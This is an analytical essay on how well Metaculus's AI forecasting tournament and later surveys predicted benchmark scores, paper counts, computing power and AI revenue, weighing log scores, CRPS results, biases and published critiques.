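Metaculus kept many of the long-range questions open until February or March 2025, so people could revise their forecasts after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. To judge how well the tournament's entrants predicted six or more years ahead, someone will need to compare the results with the forecasts as they stood in spring 2021.

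The later forecasts for paper counts would require much faster growth than in 2021 and 2022. The median Metaculus forecast was 6,970 papers on AI safety and interpretability for 2021 through 2026. To reach that total, researchers would have had to publish more than twice as many papers a year as they did in the two years to February 2023. The forecast for few-shot learning papers for 2020 through 2026 rose from 19,200 to more than 20,000 by the time the question closed (Metaculus, 2020).

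The median forecast for the largest training run, on Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, was about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, some 2,300 times the February 2023 result. The middle half of the forecast spanned a factor of more than 150, so forecasters were very unsure.

The supercomputer forecast already looks too high. In Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021), the median for June 2030 is 49.9 exaFLOPS. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists the fastest machine in June 2026, China's LineShine, at 2.198 exaFLOPS, only twice the November 2022 record. Matching the median would take a machine about 23 times faster than LineShine within four years, and matching even the forecast's 25th percentile would take one nine times faster.

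## How accurate the forecasts were, and how firm that verdict is

In an early review, *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far*, Hobbhahn (2022) looked at 22 questions forecast in December 2020 and January 2021. Hobbhahn judged the forecasts reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning that results fell in each part of the forecast range about as often as predicted.

These were almost certainly first-round questions. Prieto's data include 24 questions from that round, and together they look well calibrated. Six results fell in the lowest quarter of the forecast distribution, five in the second, six in the third and seven in the highest. But all seven in the highest quarter were benchmark scores, while four of the nine results on papers or computing power fell in the lowest. Forecasts tended to be too low for benchmarks and too high for papers and computing power, and pooling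 the questions hid these opposite errors.

### Opposite biases

The result was the same when Prieto pooled all 69 settled questions in July 2023. He used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between an observed spread and an expected one. At the usual 5% level, the test could not rule out the even spread of outcome percentiles expected of an unbiased crowd.

The results were different when the questions were split by type. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and paper counts. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that error was small enough that it could be due to chance. The table gives averages calculated from Prieto's figures for each question.

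| Kind of question | Average outcome percentile | Average log score | Forecasts that beat a uniform one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 63 | 0.79 | 19 of 32 |
| Paper counts | 23 | 1.00 | 14 of 17 |
| Computing power | 24 | −0.60 | 7 of 10 |
| Economic indicators | 37 | 1.21 | 8 of 10 |
| All | 44 | 0.70 | 48 of 69 |

The crowd's errors were more one-sided on paper counts than on benchmarks, but it scored better on paper counts because most of its misses there were small compared with the range of possible answers.

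Prieto suggested that AI might be advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while public attention and economic effects lagged behind. He had doubts about this reading because some of the other indicators had little to do with AI, and most of the questions came due before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

### How much the average score can bear

The crowd's average log score was 0.701, which means it typically gave the true value about 1.6 times the density that a uniform forecast would. The average for all continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17, which corresponds to about 4.5 times the uniform density. Prieto concluded that the crowd had narrowly beaten chance and had done worse than usual despite the prize money. The questions may have been harder than most or attracted less effort.

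A handful of questions have a large effect on that average.

| Questions left out | Average log score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Two on the price of graphics processors | 0.93 |
| Two on Montezuma's Revenge | 0.54 |
| Both pairs | 0.77 |
| The four with the highest scores | 0.37 |

The log score has no lower limit, so a confident miss lowers it sharply. On the June 2021 question about graphics processors, the crowd gave the true value about 1/270 of the density a uniform forecast would have given it, and scored −8.07.

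Very high scores are also possible when a record doesn't change, because forecasters can concentrate their probability on one exact number, and the narrower the forecast, the higher the score. This happened on the four highest-scoring questions: the two on Montezuma's Revenge, where the result was also at the edge of the allowed range, and the June 2021 questions on WikiText-103 and WikiSQL. The forecasters deserve some credit for expecting no change, but the size of these scores is partly an artefact. The other 28 benchmark questions averaged only 0.04, almost exactly what a uniform forecast would have scored.

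The median score, 0.868, is less sensitive to extreme scores than the average and suggests that the crowd's forecasts were usually informative. If the 69 scores were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 0.2 to 1.2.

The 69 questions are not independent, because they covered only 30 subjects. The record on WikiText-103 was 14.8 in both January 2022 and February 2023, so a single advance made the crowd look too cautious twice. The same happened with One Billion Word. Allowing for this repetition widens the interval around the tournament's average to roughly 0 to 1.4. The average is still clearly below 2.17, but it is less certain that the forecasts were better than a uniform forecast.

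The evidence of bias on benchmarks is also weaker because several questions covered the same benchmark. Prieto's regression found that the other three kinds of question had lower outcome percentiles than benchmarks, with p-values below 0.01, but it treated every question as independent evidence. Counting each benchmark once, the average outcome percentile was above 50 for nine of the 13, and for one of those nine it was only 51. If each benchmark were equally likely to fall above or below 50, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

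### Horizon, crowd size and the earlier series

Prieto found no sign that forecasts were worse on questions with longer horizons, even after controlling for question type. But a large effect is still possible, because the 95% interval for the change in log score ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per day. That is about 0.7 points a year in either direction, as much as the average score.

Scores did not rise with the number of forecasters or forecasts either. This mildly conflicts with a study of a larger set of Metaculus questions, which found that bigger crowds did better. Prieto noted that time may confound that comparison, since a question that stays open longer gathers both more forecasters and more information. Each settled question in the tournament also drew at least 26 people, and the benefit of adding more may level off before 30, so the result can't show whether five people would have done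 as well as fifty.

The tournament's forecasts look worse than those in Metaculus's earlier AI series, from late 2019 and early 2020. Forecasters in that series, some of them AI safety experts, averaged 1.766 on 11 continuous questions without the tournament's prizes. Prieto found no bias in their forecasts, and only very weak evidence that they were underconfident on the series' 23 yes-or-no questions.

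This comparison doesn't show that experts forecast better than people competing for prize money. The questions were different, and 11 is a small sample. If those scores varied as much as the tournament's did, the gap between the two averages is only about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance.

### Metaculus's objections

Mühlbacher, of Metaculus, raised several objections under Prieto's post. One was that comparing closing forecasts with the site's 2.17 was unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which was unusual for Metaculus. He thought scores averaged over each question's lifetime would be more informative, though he expected a broadly similar picture. Prieto agreed that the long wait was an important caveat if answers to other questions on the site usually came much less than a year after closing, but had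 not checked whether they did.

The objection is a good one, since 32 of the 69 questions had horizons of more than a year, but horizon length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The average horizon was about 390 days, so even the steepest decline within Prieto's interval, 0.002 points a day, would account for about 0.8 points of a gap of almost 1.5.

Another reason to distrust the comparison is that a log score depends on how wide a range the question's author allowed. If the author doubles the range by adding values that nobody expects, the uniform forecast's density halves and the crowd's score rises by one point, although its forecast is no better. An average over thousands of unrelated questions partly reflects such choices.

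Mühlbacher also objected to the finding that about 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform one. In his dice example, even a perfect forecast does so only two-thirds of the time, so a figure like 70% can sound worse than it is. Prieto replied that anyone who knows how dice behave should use that knowledge as the baseline, and that he had assumed a uniform forecast was the best baseline available for these AI questions.

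That assumption seems too generous to the crowd. Forecasters knew the current record on each benchmark and could look up how fast it had been rising. Extrapolating that trend would have been a harder baseline to beat, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

Metaculus had already defended its record on AI earlier in 2023, using a different measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The range of possible answers is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

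CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1[o ≤ x])² dx

Here o is the true value, and F(x) is the probability the forecast gave to a value of x or less. The term 1[o ≤ x] equals 1 if the true value is x or less, and 0 otherwise. The formula treats the forecast as a yes-or-no prediction at every possible threshold, squares each error and takes the average. A perfect forecast scores 0, while a uniform forecast scores about 0.08 if the true value is in the middle of the range and 0.33 if it is at either end.

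Metaculus scored forecasts this way on all 88 of its resolved continuous AI questions, most of which probably came from the tournament. The Community Prediction scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, while a uniform forecast would have scored 0.172. The crowd's error was 40% to 44% smaller than the uniform forecast's. When the analysts resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the crowd did as badly as the uniform forecast in less than 0.1% of the samples.

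This is a much better result than "narrowly beats chance", but the two findings are compatible. CRPS gives credit for being close, and its penalty can never exceed 1, however confident the mistake. The log score depends only on the density a forecast assigned to the exact answer. The crowd was often close to the right answer but overconfident. On PASCAL-Context in June 2021, its median was within two percentage points of the result, but its distribution was so narrow that it scored −1.24.

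In the discussion of that analysis, Metaculus staff acknowledged that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on its worst AI questions and that extremising had made this worse. A reader reported average log scores on continuous AI questions of 0.969 for the Community Prediction and 0.842 for the Metaculus Prediction. Prieto used the Metaculus Prediction, so he may have slightly understated how well the crowd could do.

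None of this work is fully independent. Metaculus was assessing its own product, and Prieto's analysis appeared on the website of the organisation that had commissioned the forecasts. Prieto warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results, and Mühlbacher caught some errors after publication.

Two other studies covered wider sets of AI questions. One, Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), found weak, inconclusive evidence from 64 questions that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. Many questions were still unresolved. The person who wrote many of them told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but he had not done so 18 months later.

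In March 2023, Vasco Grilo found that Metaculus did worse on a sample of yes-or-no AI questions than on its questions in general. Metaculus responded with a larger sample of 64 yes-or-no AI questions. The Community Prediction had an average squared error of 0.207 on these, while the Metaculus Prediction, which was more confident, had a lower error of 0.182. Always answering 50% would have given 0.25.

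### Whether the benchmark bias lasted

Mühlbacher asked whether the bias on benchmarks was real or due to chance. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress. He did not assume the bias would continue, because forecasters had probably learned to expect faster progress. He thought the evidence of bias on other kinds of questions was much weaker, partly because the surge in graphics processor prices was temporary.

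In August 2023 Metaculus opened a question on how much its Community Prediction would keep underestimating benchmark progress. Metaculus does not seem to have publicised a result, but there is some evidence from other forecasting projects.

Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 were mostly too low. In *Forecasting AI Overview*, Steinhardt wrote that his Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress again in their second year. Metaculus did better that year, about as well as Steinhardt's own forecasts.

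A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with proven forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. But according to the institute's summary, language models scored much higher than the groups had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts), and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

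Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews AI Digest's survey of 421 people. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
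| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Four of the five benchmark results were higher than the median forecast, though two only narrowly. The fifth, on SWE-bench Verified, was lower. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration.

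This doesn't prove that forecasters in general had learned from earlier mistakes. The respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A group with those views might also have done well in 2021. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did about equally well on the survey.

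Forecasters were still anchoring on the current record. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

The largest error was now on an economic measure, and it went in the opposite direction from the tournament's. Revenue at the three companies was nearly double the median forecast, and only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained it. This was partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimated that with the correct figure, even the faster growth rates respondents had in mind would have led to a forecast of only about $19 billion. In a post on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, one respondent reported being somewhat too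 optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the usual pattern.
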